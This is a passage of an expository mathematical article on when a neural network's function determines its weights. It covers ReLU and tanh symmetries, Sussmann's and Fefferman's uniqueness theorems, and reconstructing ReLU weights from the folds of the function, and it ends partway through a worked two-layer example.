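# Identifiability of deep neural networks: when a function determines its parameters, and what follows for sample complexity and interpretability

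## What it means for a function to determine its parameters

A feedforward neural network computes a function by passing a vector through a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation, to every coordinate of the result. In symbols, hidden layer $\ell$ computes

$$a^{(\ell)} = \sigma\big(W^{(\ell)}a^{(\ell-1)} + b^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad a^{(0)} = x.$$

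The final layer multiplies and adds in the same way but usually skips the activation. Each coordinate of a hidden layer is a *neuron*, and the *architecture* is the number of layers and the number of neurons in each. Most of the theory uses one of two activations, either ReLU, which returns max(0, z), or the hyperbolic tangent tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1.

Once the architecture is fixed, a network is specified by the list θ of its weights and biases, the *parameters*. If the layers have widths $n_0, \dots, n_m$, the list has $S = \sum_{i=1}^m n_i(n_{i-1}+1)$ entries, since each neuron after the input layer has a bias and one weight for every neuron in the previous layer. The *realization map* sends θ to the function $f_\theta$ that the network computes with those parameters. Different lists can give the same function, and the set of all lists that give a particular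 function is the *fiber* of that function. Studying identifiability means working out what the fibers look like, and in particular whether θ can be recovered from the architecture and the value of $f_\theta$ at every input.

A neural network's function almost never determines its parameters in the literal sense, because the architecture allows some parameter changes that leave the function unchanged. These changes occur even in a very small network.

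### A network with nine parameters

Take two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output. Each hidden neuron has two weights and a bias, and so does the output, which makes S = 9. One choice of the nine numbers gives

$$f(x_1,x_2) = 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2 - 1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 - x_2 + 2) + 1.$$

At the input (2, 1) the hidden neurons output 3 and 7, and the network returns 5·3 − 2·7 + 1 = 2.

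If we swap the order of the two neurons, moving each one's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight with it, we get a different point in nine-dimensional space, but the sum has the same terms. We can also keep the original order, multiply the first neuron's incoming weights and bias by 5, and divide its outgoing weight by 5. The neuron then outputs 15 instead of 3, its outgoing weight falls from 5 to 1, and the total is 1·15 − 2·7 + 1, which is again 2.

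| | Neuron 1: weights, bias | Neuron 2: weights, bias | Outgoing weights, output bias | Hidden activations at (2, 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2, −1 | 3, −1, 2 | 5, −2, 1 | 3, 7 | 2 |
| Swapped | 3, −1, 2 | 1, 2, −1 | −2, 5, 1 | 7, 3 | 2 |
| Rescaled | 5, 10, −5 | 3, −1, 2 | 1, −2, 1 | 15, 7 | 2 |

Swapping and rescaling preserve the network's output for every input, not just (2, 1). Swapping only reorders the terms of a sum. Rescaling works because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for every c > 0, so the factor cancels in the next layer. The factor must be positive because with c = −1, the first neuron would receive −3 on the input (2, 1) and output 0, and the network would return −13.

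Each of the H = 2 hidden neurons has its own free scale, and there are G = 2 orderings, so the fiber of this function contains at least two separate two-dimensional sheets. Deeper networks have the same freedom at every hidden layer. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, write both operations in a single formula. Numbering the layers from the input, let $P_\ell$ be a permutation matrix and $D_\ell$ a diagonal matrix of positive scales for layer $\ell$, with both equal to the identity at the input and the output. Then

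$$\tilde W^{(\ell)} = P_\ell D_\ell\, W^{(\ell)} D_{\ell-1}^{-1} P_{\ell-1}^{-1}, \qquad \tilde b^{(\ell)} = P_\ell D_\ell\, b^{(\ell)}$$

gives the same function as the original weights, because each layer undoes the change that the previous layer made to its output.

Rescaling a tanh neuron by a positive factor other than 1 changes the function. If the nine-parameter network used tanh, its first neuron would contribute 5·tanh(3) ≈ 4.975 at (2, 1), but after the rescaling by 5 it would contribute tanh(15) ≈ 1.000. Reversing the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight together does preserve the function, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z) and so −5·tanh(−3) equals 5·tanh(3). Two neurons allow four sign patterns and two orderings, which makes eight parameter lists for the same function, whereas the ReLU network has infinitely many. Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026)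 point out in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* that power activations $t^m$ allow rescaling by any nonzero factor, ReLU by any positive factor, and tanh only by ±1. Attention layers have their own, larger families of parameter changes that preserve the function.

The *standard symmetries* are reorderings, together with positive rescalings for ReLU or sign flips for tanh. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) calls the ReLU ones trivial symmetries.

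### Global, local and generic identifiability

The standard symmetries never change the function, so the useful definition of identifiability ignores them. A parameter θ is *identifiable* if its fiber contains only its images under the standard symmetries, meaning that whenever $f_\eta = f_\theta$, some combination of reorderings and permitted rescalings turns θ into η. Any other way of changing the parameters without changing the function is a *hidden symmetry*, the term that Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) use in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*.

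The nine numbers above pass this test. The graph of the function has creases along two lines, x₁ + 2x₂ = 1 and 3x₁ − x₂ = −2, so any other network with two hidden neurons that computes the same function needs one neuron for each crease. Apart from order and scale, its hidden neurons could differ only in which side of the line each is active on. Because ReLU(z) = ReLU(−z) + z, switching a neuron's side changes the function by a linear term. Whether one or both neurons switch, the total change varies with the input, so the output bias cannot cancel it. If the first outgoing weight were 0, however, the first neuron's two incoming weights and bias could take any values without changing the function.

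Identifiability is a property of a particular parameter θ. Theorems about it differ in how far from θ one looks for other parameters that give the same function, and in how many values of θ the result holds for. These two differences are easy to confuse.

*Global* identifiability compares θ with every other point in the parameter space, while *local* identifiability compares it only with points in some small neighbourhood of θ. The single-parameter model f(x) = θ²x shows the difference. The values 2 and −2 both give 4x, so 2 is not globally identifiable (unless one counts the sign change as a symmetry), but it is locally identifiable because no other number close to 2 gives 4x. In a ReLU network, reordering the neurons typically moves the parameters far from θ, so local statements, as Bona-Pellissier and colleagues describe them, need an exception only for rescaling. *Identifiability of Deep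 Polynomial Neural Networks* (2025) mostly uses an intermediate notion, *finite* identifiability, which allows finitely many inequivalent parameter lists to give the same function.

*Generic* identifiability holds when every parameter θ outside a set of measure zero is identifiable. A θ drawn at random from a continuous distribution is then identifiable with probability one. The network with the zero outgoing weight does not rule out generic identifiability, because a random weight has probability zero of being exactly zero.

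For some ReLU architectures, however, generic claims are simply false. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, work through a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output, where the output also passes through a ReLU:

$$x \mapsto \sigma\big(e\,\sigma(ax+b) + f\,\sigma(cx+d) + g\big).$$

It has seven parameters. Suppose d is negative and the other six are positive. The function is then flat at height g until it bends at −b/a, and it bends again at −d/c. Two bend points, two slopes and a height determine it, so the fiber near θ has 7 − 5 = 2 dimensions, which are the two free scales. Now suppose c and f are positive and the other five are negative. The first hidden neuron then does not affect the output, and the function is zero up to a single bend and has a constant slope after it. The bend point and the slope determine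 it, so the fiber has 7 − 2 = 5 dimensions. Each case depends only on the signs of the parameters, so each fills a region of positive volume.

Theorems about ReLU networks therefore often guarantee only that every parameter in *some* open set is identifiable. The "most" in Grillo and Montúfar's title refers to architectures, not parameters. Their theorem covers every architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two, and for each it guarantees a nonempty open set of identifiable parameters, which could be small. These parameters are identifiable among all parameters, whereas an earlier theorem by Phuong and Lampert, for networks whose layers never widen, established uniqueness only among generic parameters.

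### The same question in statistics

The term *identifiable* comes from statistics and econometrics. In those fields, a statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each parameter value θ, and the model is identifiable if different values of θ always give different distributions. Dufour and Hsiao (2007), in *Identification*, illustrate a failure of identifiability with a normal variable whose mean is μ₁ − μ₂. Data can determine the difference, but infinitely many pairs (μ₁, μ₂) have the same difference, and telling them apart requires outside information such as μ₂ = 3μ₁.

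A quantity computed from θ can be identifiable even where θ is not, provided it has the same value for all equivalent parameters. In the nine-parameter network, the first neuron's outgoing weight can be any positive number, but the product of that weight and the neuron's incoming weight from x₁ is 5 in every rescaled copy. The function $f_\theta$ is trivially such a quantity, so someone who only wants predictions may never need to know which θ produced it.

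A network becomes a statistical model when we draw inputs x from some distribution and observe $y = f_\theta(x)$ plus noise, such as normal noise. Unlimited data then determine the function only where inputs occur. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues consider the one-neuron network ReLU(x + a) − a with a > 0, which equals x wherever x ≥ −a and is constant below that. If inputs cover the whole real line, the location of the bend determines a, but if all inputs are at least 1, every positive a produces the same data. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, call a parameter change a *data-dependent symmetry* if it preserves the outputs on particular data but not necessarily on other inputs.

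Statisticians have also long known about the reordering problem. In a mixture model, each observation comes from one of r hidden classes, and the r! ways of naming the classes all give the same distribution. In *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) regard this "label swapping" as mostly harmless, though less so for Bayesian methods. They argue that the classical definition is too strict even with labels set aside. Their main example is the mixture of Bernoulli products, which sorts individuals into classes by a list of yes-or-no traits. Practitioners had used it for decades, for instance to identify bacteria, although some of its parameter values are known not to be identifiable. With enough traits, those values form a set of measure zero, and inference still works.

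They also warn that counting parameters and dimensions is not enough to show that a model is identifiable. Goodman's three-class model with four binary traits has 14 parameters, but its distributions form only a 13-dimensional set, so infinitely many parameter settings produce each typical distribution. Counting misses this because the distributions lie in a 15-dimensional space, which seems large enough for every parameter setting to have its own distribution.

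The standard test for local identifiability comes from *Identification in Parametric Models* (Rothenberg, 1971), which showed that, under weak regularity conditions, a parameter is locally identifiable exactly when the information matrix is nonsingular. This matrix measures how much the data distribution changes when θ moves slightly in each direction. A ReLU network in its original parameters fails the test, because a small rescaling changes θ but not the function. For the nine-parameter network, the matrix has rank at most 9 − 2 = 7. One remedy is to fix the scales by convention, for example by requiring each hidden neuron's incoming weight vector to have length one, much as the constraint μ₂ = 3μ₁ makes the parameters identifiable in the normal example.

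The regularity conditions are necessary. In the model f(x) = θ²x, the derivative with respect to θ is zero at θ = 0, so the information is zero there, even though no other θ gives the zero function. Singular statistics studies points where the rank drops in this way.

### Parameters, representations and explanations

People who ask whether a trained network has a unique inner structure may mean its parameters, its hidden representations, or an explanation of how it works. An answer about one does not carry over to the others.

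The hidden representation of an input is the vector of activations it produces in some layer. Researchers often compare representations using the inner products between the vectors for different inputs, and *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) uses these inner products to describe a layer's geometry. Swapping neurons changes θ but preserves every inner product, while rescaling changes some of them. In the nine-parameter network, the inputs (2, 1) and (0, 0) have hidden vectors (3, 7) and (0, 2), and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.92. After the rescaling by 5, the vectors are (15, 7) and (0, 2), and the cosine is 0.42. The two representations have become less similar, even though the parameter is identifiable and the function has not changed.

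Representations can also agree when parameters cannot match. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, consider two models, possibly of different architectures, that give identical output scores through a linear last layer. If their last hidden layers have the same width, and under some nondegeneracy assumptions, an invertible linear map takes one model's final hidden vectors to the other's. Whether that makes the representations "the same" depends on which transformations one allows, and invertible linear maps allow far more than reordering and rescaling. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, report that two-layer linear networks can also have similar representations while computing different functions.

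Whether a network's explanation is identifiable is a separate question from whether its parameters are. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as a simple algorithm together with an account of where in the network it runs, and calls an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards. The question concerns a single trained network whose weights are all known, so no theorem about fibers can settle it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) likewise distinguishes the non-uniqueness of circuits, the subnetworks that reproduce some behaviour, from the non-uniqueness of parameters.

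### Why people have cared

One reason is that unidentified parameters cannot be consistently estimated, as Dufour and Hsiao note. If several values fit the truth equally well, more data will not single out one of them. With a unique solution, predicting well would also mean recovering the parameters. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues prove a result of this type for data generated by a ReLU network that meets certain conditions. Any network of the same architecture that also meets them and predicts perfectly must have the same parameters, up to reordering and rescaling.

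The other reason is interpretation, since someone who interprets a neuron's weights seems to need the function to determine them. Otherwise the interpretation might describe an arbitrary choice among many sets of weights that compute the same function. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite this as a motivation, though they also call recoverable parameters a possible curse. A competitor could copy a model that cost millions to train, and an attacker who knows the weights can compute the gradients that many adversarial attacks rely on.

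## Why tanh networks have essentially unique weights

In a tanh network with one hidden layer of h neurons, sign flips and reorderings give a typical function at least $2^h\,h!$ parameter lists, or about 3.7 billion for ten neurons. In 1990 Robert Hecht-Nielsen asked whether such a function has any others. If it doesn't, a search for good weights in the ten-neuron network could cover just one 3.7-billionth of the parameter space and still reach every function the network can compute. *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces* (1993), which Hecht-Nielsen wrote with Chen and Lu, gives simple equations for search regions that contain no superfluous copies.

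Chen and colleagues also proved a partial answer. According to *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023), they showed that every analytic transformation of the whole parameter space (one with a convergent power series) that leaves all functions unchanged is a combination of reorderings and sign flips. The answer is partial because two particular parameter lists could still give the same function by coincidence, without any smooth transformation of the whole space connecting them. To exclude such coincidences, one has to work out the fiber of each function separately.

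### Sussmann's theorem for one hidden layer

The mathematician Héctor Sussmann did this in 1992 for networks of the form

$$f(x) = d + \sum_{i=1}^h a_i \tanh(b_i\cdot x + c_i),$$

where neuron i has incoming weights $b_i$, bias $c_i$ and outgoing weight $a_i$. His theorem needs three conditions:

- No outgoing weight $a_i$ is zero.
- No incoming weight vector $b_i$ is zero, since such a neuron would be constant.
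- No two neurons are equal up to sign, meaning that $(b_i, c_i)$ is never equal to $(b_j, c_j)$ or to $(-b_j, -c_j)$ for different i and j.

A parameter that meets all three is identifiable. Its fiber has exactly $2^h\,h!$ points, which differ only by reorderings and sign flips. The network is also minimal, meaning no tanh network with fewer hidden neurons computes the same function.

All three conditions are necessary, because breaking any of them makes a neuron redundant. We could delete a neuron with no outgoing weight, absorb a constant neuron into the output bias, or merge two neurons that are equal up to sign. The conditions are easy to check from the weights. The nine-parameter network from the previous section meets them when tanh replaces ReLU, so the eight parameter lists counted there are the entire fiber.

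The theorem also gives a test for whether two such networks compute the same function. If the networks have one input, we can flip signs until every incoming weight is positive, then sort the neurons by incoming weight, breaking ties by bias. Farrugia-Roberts uses these steps in a procedure that assigns one standard parameter list to each function. Two networks that meet Sussmann's conditions compute the same function exactly when their lists match.

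### Why equal functions force the neurons to match

Suppose a second network, with parameters $a'_j, b'_j, c'_j, d'$, meets the same conditions and computes the same function. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

$$\sum_i a_i \tanh(b_i\cdot x + c_i) - \sum_j a'_j \tanh(b'_j\cdot x + c'_j) = d' - d \quad\text{for every } x.$$

This is a linear relation among shifted and scaled copies of tanh and the constant function. The proof works because there are hardly any such relations. If every incoming weight vector $b_i$ is nonzero and no two neurons are equal up to sign, the functions $1, \tanh(b_1\cdot x + c_1), \dots, \tanh(b_n\cdot x + c_n)$ are linearly independent, so a weighted sum of them is zero everywhere only if every coefficient is zero.

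If a neuron of the first network is not equal up to sign to any neuron of the second, its term cannot combine with any other term in the relation and keeps its nonzero coefficient $a_i$, which contradicts independence. So every neuron in the first network has a partner in the second and, by symmetry, vice versa. The partners are unique because neither network contains two neurons that are equal up to sign, so the networks have the same number of neurons.

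Once we flip signs where necessary, partners have identical incoming weights and biases. Their terms combine into $(a_i - a'_i)\tanh(b_i\cdot x + c_i)$, and independence implies $a_i = a'_i$. This leaves $d = d'$, so the second network is a reordered, sign-flipped copy of the first.

A network with the same architecture cannot compute the same function if it breaks the conditions. Deleting and merging its redundant neurons would leave a smaller network that meets the conditions and computes the same function. By the argument above, the smaller network would have exactly h neurons, so the larger one must have more than h.

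Independence itself still needs a proof, and Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, give a short one that uses complex inputs. On the real line tanh stays between −1 and 1, but at the imaginary points ±iπ/2, ±3iπ/2 and so on it has *poles*, points where its size grows without bound. With a single input t, the function tanh(bt + c) has its poles at

$$t = \frac{-c + i\pi\left(m + \tfrac12\right)}{b}, \qquad m = 0, \pm1, \pm2, \dots$$

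The poles of tanh(bx + c) lie on the vertical line through −c/b in the complex plane. They are spaced π/|b| apart, and the nearest ones are π/(2|b|) from the real axis.

The poles of several neurons cannot all cancel in a weighted sum. Neurons with columns at different places have no poles in common, so their poles cannot cancel. Two neurons that share a column, and so have the same −c/b, must differ in |b|, because otherwise they would be equal up to sign, which the conditions exclude. The neuron with the largest |b| in a column therefore has a pole closer to the real axis than any pole of the others, and nothing cancels it. Since the sum has at least one pole, it is not constant. Networks with several inputs reduce to this case if we restrict x to a suitable line through the origin. Such a line exists because only finitely many families of directions make two neurons coincide or a neuron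 constant.

The poles also show where the weights are stored in the function. If we fix x₂ = 0 in the tanh version of the nine-parameter network, it becomes

$$5\tanh(t - 1) - 2\tanh(3t + 2) + 1.$$

One column of poles has real part 1 and gaps of π, and the other has real part −2/3 and gaps of π/3. The second column gives |b| = 3 and c/b = 2/3, so the neuron's weight and bias are (3, 2) or (−3, −2). Near each pole $t_0$ in that column, the function behaves like $r/(t - t_0)$ with $r = a/b = -2/3$, so the outgoing weight a is −2 if b = 3. Fixing x₁ = 0 instead gives the weights from the other input, and we can use the biases to match the weights that belong to the same neuron.

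### Other activations and recurrent networks

Apart from the poles, this proof uses only two properties of tanh, that it is odd and that its shifted and scaled copies are linearly independent. Albertini and Sontag, in *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets*, call the second the *independence property*. Sussmann's argument works for any odd activation with this property. ReLU lacks it because ReLU(2x) = 2·ReLU(x) relates two neurons that are not equal up to sign. The square function also lacks it because 1, (x+1)², (x+2)² and (x+3)² are four functions in the three-dimensional space of quadratics. Kůrková and Kainen (1994), in *Functionally Equivalent Feedforward Neural Networks*, characterized which pairs of weight vectors give the same function for one hidden layer with a quite general activation.

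Helmke and Williamson (1992) took a different approach in *Rational Parametrizations of Neural Networks*, using rational functions (quotients of polynomials) to settle uniqueness for one-hidden-layer networks with almost any analytic activation. In the special case of one input and no biases, the coefficient of $x^k$ in the network's power series is the activation's own coefficient times $\sum_i a_i b_i^k$. Up to a shift in the index, these sums are also the coefficients of $\sum_i a_i/(s - b_i)$ expanded in powers of $1/s$, and the poles of that function are the incoming weights $b_i$. Tanh's even coefficients are zero, so half of these sums cannot be recovered and the signs of the $b_i$ stay undetermined.

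Albertini and Sontag took the question to recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into one another over time. *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* (1993) covers continuous time, and *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks* covers discrete time. In a discrete-time network the state x, the input u and the output y follow

$$x^{+} = \sigma(Ax + Bu), \qquad y = Cx,$$

where $x^+$ is the state one step later. Sussmann's conditions partly carry over. The rows of B must be nonzero, and no two of them may be equal up to sign. The other requirement is *observability*, which means that for any two different starting states, some sequence of inputs makes the outputs differ. Under these conditions, as Albertini and Sontag prove for odd activations with the independence property, input-output behaviour determines A, B, C and the starting state up to reordering and sign flips.

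Observability is necessary too. If two starting states always produced the same outputs, a network started from one would be indistinguishable from the same network started from the other. A reordering or sign flip could not account for this, because any nontrivial one changes B.

### Reading a deep network from its singularities

With several hidden layers, subtracting two equal functions no longer gives a relation among simple copies of tanh. Each neuron in the last hidden layer applies tanh to an unknown network function, and the independence property does not cover such compositions. Charles Fefferman found a way around this and proved the first uniqueness theorem for deep networks. The theorem shows that the function determines even the number of layers and their widths. The full proof is in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (Fefferman, 1994). Fefferman and Markel (1993)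 give a shorter account in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* and credit Hecht-Nielsen with posing the problem.

The argument first reduces the network to one input and one output, then extends the output function to complex inputs. First-layer neurons have columns of evenly spaced poles, as before. But near a pole $t_0$ of a first-layer neuron, the input to a second-layer neuron grows like a constant divided by $t - t_0$, so it takes infinitely many of the values at which tanh has a pole. The second-layer neuron therefore has infinitely many poles that accumulate at $t_0$.

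The function tanh(2·tanh(t)), a chain of two neurons, is simple enough to work out by hand. The inner tanh has a pole at iπ/2, and the outer one has poles wherever 2·tanh(t) equals an odd multiple of iπ/2. Among the outer tanh's poles on the side of iπ/2 nearer the real axis, the five farthest from iπ/2 lie at the following distances from it.

| Distance from iπ/2 | Reciprocal of distance | Increase from previous reciprocal |
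|---|---|---|
| 0.905 | 1.10 | |
| 0.401 | 2.49 | 1.39 |
| 0.249 | 4.01 | 1.52 |
| 0.180 | 5.56 | 1.55 |
| 0.141 | 7.12 | 1.56 |

The distances shrink towards zero, but their reciprocals become evenly spaced, with gaps that approach π/2 ≈ 1.57. In general, if the inner neuron is tanh(t) and the connecting weight is w, the gaps approach π/|w|. The poles around iπ/2 therefore show that the weight between the two neurons is 2 or −2.

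Fefferman turned this into a procedure that uses only the output function. Sing(0) is the set of points to which the function does not extend, Sing(1) is the set of points where Sing(0) accumulates, Sing(2) is the set of points where Sing(1) accumulates, and so on. Each step removes the singularities of the last remaining layer. The number of steps until the set is empty is the number of layers that apply tanh, which in Fefferman's networks includes the output layer. For tanh(2·tanh(t)), Sing(1) consists of the poles of the inner neuron and Sing(2) is empty, so the network has two tanh layers.

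The last nonempty set consists of the first layer's columns. Counting them gives the number of first-layer neurons, and their positions and gaps give the weights and biases up to sign. We can then look near a pole of a neuron whose weights we already know, invert the distances as in the table, and find one nearly evenly spaced sequence for each neuron in the next layer. Repeating this layer by layer recovers the remaining weights and, with more work, the biases.

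Fefferman and Markel acknowledge gaps in this sketch. One is that evenly spaced sequences can merge. For example, the odd and even integers together make up all the integers, so the combined set alone isn't enough to tell whether it came from two neurons or one. Another is that two neurons in the same layer can have a pole at the same point, and their contributions to the next layer may cancel there, removing the singularity from the output. The full proof handles such disappearances by working with sets that match the expected pattern only approximately.

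Fefferman's genericity conditions are designed to keep the sequences apart:

- Every weight is nonzero.
- The biases in each layer are nonzero and have distinct absolute values.
- If two neurons in layer ℓ receive weights from the same neuron, the ratio of those weights is not a fraction p/q with q between 1 and $100\,D_\ell^2$, where $D_\ell$ is the number of neurons in layer ℓ.

These conditions hold generically, but weights that are changed after training may violate them. Some 8-bit formats store all the weights of a layer as whole multiples, from −127 to 127, of a common step. The ratio of any two nonzero weights is then a fraction with a denominator of at most 127, but the third condition forbids denominators up to 400 even in a layer of two neurons. Pruning, which sets many weights to zero, violates the first condition. Vlačić and Bölcskei similarly object that practitioners would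 not consider full connectivity and nonzero biases generic. Even the simple network tanh(2·tanh(t)) falls outside the theorem, because its biases are zero. Fefferman thought it would be interesting to find minimal hypotheses.

### Affine symmetries and the general tanh theorem

Vlačić and Bölcskei found them, by starting from the activation function instead of a particular architecture. They observe that every sign flip comes from the identity tanh(t) + tanh(−t) = 0, which one can regard as a network of two neurons that outputs zero for every input. More generally, an *affine symmetry* of an activation ρ is a relation

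$$\sum_s \alpha_s\,\rho(\beta_s t + \gamma_s) = \zeta \quad\text{for every } t,$$

with a constant ζ and no redundant terms. Any such relation is a recipe for rewriting networks. Where some neurons in a network match part of the relation, we can replace them with the rest of it and adjust the outgoing weights and biases, and the function stays the same.

For some activations the rewriting changes the architecture. The clipped ReLU, which returns t between 0 and 1 and is constant outside that range, satisfies

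$$\rho(t) = \tfrac12\rho(2t) + \tfrac12\rho(2t - 1).$$

We can therefore keep replacing one neuron with two, which gives infinitely many networks of different widths that compute the same function. This is not possible with tanh because, as Sussmann had already proved, its only affine symmetries are the sign flip and the trivial relation that subtracts a neuron from itself.

Vlačić and Bölcskei give an exact condition for when affine symmetries account for every pair of equivalent *regular* networks, which are networks where every neuron leads to the output and no affine symmetry allows the removal of a neuron. The symmetries can turn any regular network into any other with the same function exactly when the only regular network that computes zero is the trivial one with no neurons. They compare this to linear algebra, where a linear map sends different vectors to different places exactly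 when it sends only the zero vector to zero. One direction is fairly intuitive. If two regular networks compute the same function but the symmetries can't turn one into the other, we can combine them so that their outputs cancel, remove whatever the symmetries allow, and be left with a nontrivial network that computes zero.

For tanh, it remains to show that a regular network with at least one neuron never computes zero, and we again look for poles. Suppose shallower regular networks have poles. Near such a pole p, the change of variable $z' = 1/(z-p)$ turns each relevant last-layer neuron into approximately tanh(βz′ + γ), with an error inside the tanh that vanishes as z′ grows. This is almost the one-layer problem, except that the errors could make the poles cancel. Vlačić and Bölcskei rule that out by measuring how densely the poles of different neurons coincide. If the poles coincide often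 enough to cancel, the errors must be exactly proportional. The inputs to two of the neurons, suitably rescaled, then differ by a constant, so either the two neurons have proportional incoming weights or a shallower regular network is constant. The second possibility contradicts the assumption about shallower networks, and the one-layer argument handles the first. The ratio condition on the weights is no longer necessary.

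The theorem covers every regular tanh network, including sparse networks and those with connections that skip layers. Two such networks compute the same function only if they have the same wiring and their weights differ only by reorderings and sign flips. This settles the problem Fefferman left open. In an ordinary layered network, regularity means that Sussmann's conditions hold in each layer: every hidden neuron has a nonzero incoming weight and a nonzero outgoing weight, and no two neurons in a layer have incoming weights and biases that are equal up to sign. So depth creates no new exceptions for tanh. I find this surprising because the proof is much harder for deep networks.

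The conditions fail only on a set of measure zero, so every layered tanh architecture is generically identifiable in the global sense, unlike some ReLU architectures. The method of affine symmetries fails for ReLU because ReLU(ReLU(t)) − ReLU(t) is zero for every t. This expression is a regular network that computes zero, but it does not arise from an affine symmetry, since its two neurons are in different layers. Leaky ReLU, the absolute value and the clipped ReLU also allow nontrivial regular networks that compute zero.

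### Exact knowledge of the function

All of these theorems assume that we know the function's value at every input, without noise. Fefferman and Markel describe a network in a black box, whose outputs we can observe for arbitrary inputs, and conclude that "in principle" we have enough information to determine its weights. Vlačić and Bölcskei make the same assumption and do not offer a procedure for reconstructing a network.

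The assumption requires two networks to agree exactly and on every input, and exact agreement is the harder part to meet. Tanh networks are analytic, so two that agree exactly on a small interval (or, with several inputs, a small ball) agree everywhere. But networks with quite different weights can almost agree on an interval. The functions 100·tanh(0.01x) and 200·tanh(0.005x) approach 100 and 200 for large x, but they differ by at most 0.000025 for x between −1 and 1, because both neurons are almost linear there. Telling them apart reliably from measurements in that range with an error of 0.001 would take a very large number of samples.

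Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, constructed activations that approximate many common ones arbitrarily closely but are asymmetric, so that flipping the signs of a neuron's weights and bias changes the function. If such an activation stays within a millionth of tanh, flipping a neuron with outgoing weight 1 in a one-hidden-layer network changes the output by at most two millionths. The neuron's sign is then identifiable in theory, although hardly any experiment would detect it.

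## How the folds of a ReLU network reveal its weights

The proofs for tanh use poles in the complex plane. ReLU has no poles, but it has a corner at zero, and the neurons' corners create folds in the function the network computes. If there are enough folds and they cross in the right places, we can work out the weights from them with little more than school geometry.

### Flat pieces and folds

A neuron's *preactivation* is the weighted sum of its inputs plus its bias, before ReLU is applied. The neuron is *off* when this number is negative and *on* when it is positive. As long as no neuron switches on or off, each layer only multiplies by a matrix and adds a vector, so the output is an affine function of x (a linear function plus a constant). The network is therefore *piecewise linear*. Its input space divides into finitely many flat-sided regions, and the function is affine on each region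 and continuous across their boundaries.

A neuron's *bent hyperplane* is the set of inputs at which its preactivation is zero. For a first-layer neuron with incoming weights w and bias b, this is the ordinary hyperplane w·x + b = 0, which is a line if the network has two inputs and a plane if it has three. A second-layer neuron takes a weighted sum of first-layer outputs, which is affine in each region of input space where no first-layer neuron switches on or off. Its bent hyperplane is therefore flat inside each region, but it can bend where it crosses a first-layer hyperplane.

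A *fold* is a piece of a bent hyperplane across which the slope of the network's output changes. Some pieces are not folds. If every neuron in a later layer is off in some part of the input space, the output is constant there, and an earlier neuron can switch on or off without affecting it. Anyone who knows the function can locate its folds, but they still have to work out which neuron and layer each fold belongs to.

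### From bends to weights

Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, showed how to recover a network's weights from its folds one layer at a time. The first layer is easy because its folds are complete hyperplanes, whereas those of later layers generally bend. The equation of each hyperplane gives the neuron's weights and bias up to a common factor. Rescaling by a positive factor is one of the standard symmetries, so only the factor's sign remains to be found. The sign determines on which side of the hyperplane the neuron is active.

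Now take a second-layer neuron z that receives the output of a first-layer neuron z′ with weight w. When the input crosses the bent hyperplane of z′, that neuron turns on and starts contributing to z, so the gradient of z's preactivation changes:

$$\nabla z_{\text{on}} = \nabla z_{\text{off}} + w\,\nabla z'.$$

The fold of z is always perpendicular to this gradient, so it bends at the crossing, while the fold of z′ continues straight. Therefore, if one of two crossing folds bends, it belongs to the later layer, and if neither bends, both belong to the same layer.

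The angle of the bend gives the weight. On each side of the crossing, the fold shows the direction of the gradient of z but not its length. Since we may rescale z, we can set the length on the off side to one. Write $n_{\text{off}}$ and $n_{\text{on}}$ for the unit vectors perpendicular to the fold on the two sides. Then

$$c\,n_{\text{on}} - n_{\text{off}} = w\,\nabla z',$$

where ∇z′ is already known from the first layer and only the numbers c and w are unknown. The vectors $n_{\text{on}}$ and ∇z′ point in different directions, so there is exactly one solution. Once we have the weights of the second layer, any point on one of its folds gives the corresponding bias, and we can move on to the third layer.

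### A network with two hidden layers

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues analyse a network that is small enough to reconstruct by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(u) + \mathrm{ReLU}(v),$$

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - 1, \qquad v = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) + 2.$$

Suppose we know the architecture and the function, but not these formulas. The function has folds along two full lines, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, and along two bent lines.

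| Bent line | Where x₂ < 0 | Where x₂ > 0 | Weights from neurons 1 and 2, then bias (up to a common factor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | x₁ = 1 | x₁ − x₂ = 1 | 1, −1, −1 |
| Right | x₁ = 2 | x₁ − 2x₂ = 2 | 1, −2, −2 |

The full lines must belong to the first layer. Its neurons are therefore ReLU(±x₁) and ReLU(±x₂), up to scale. Both bent lines turn where they cross x₂ = 0, so they belong to the second layer.

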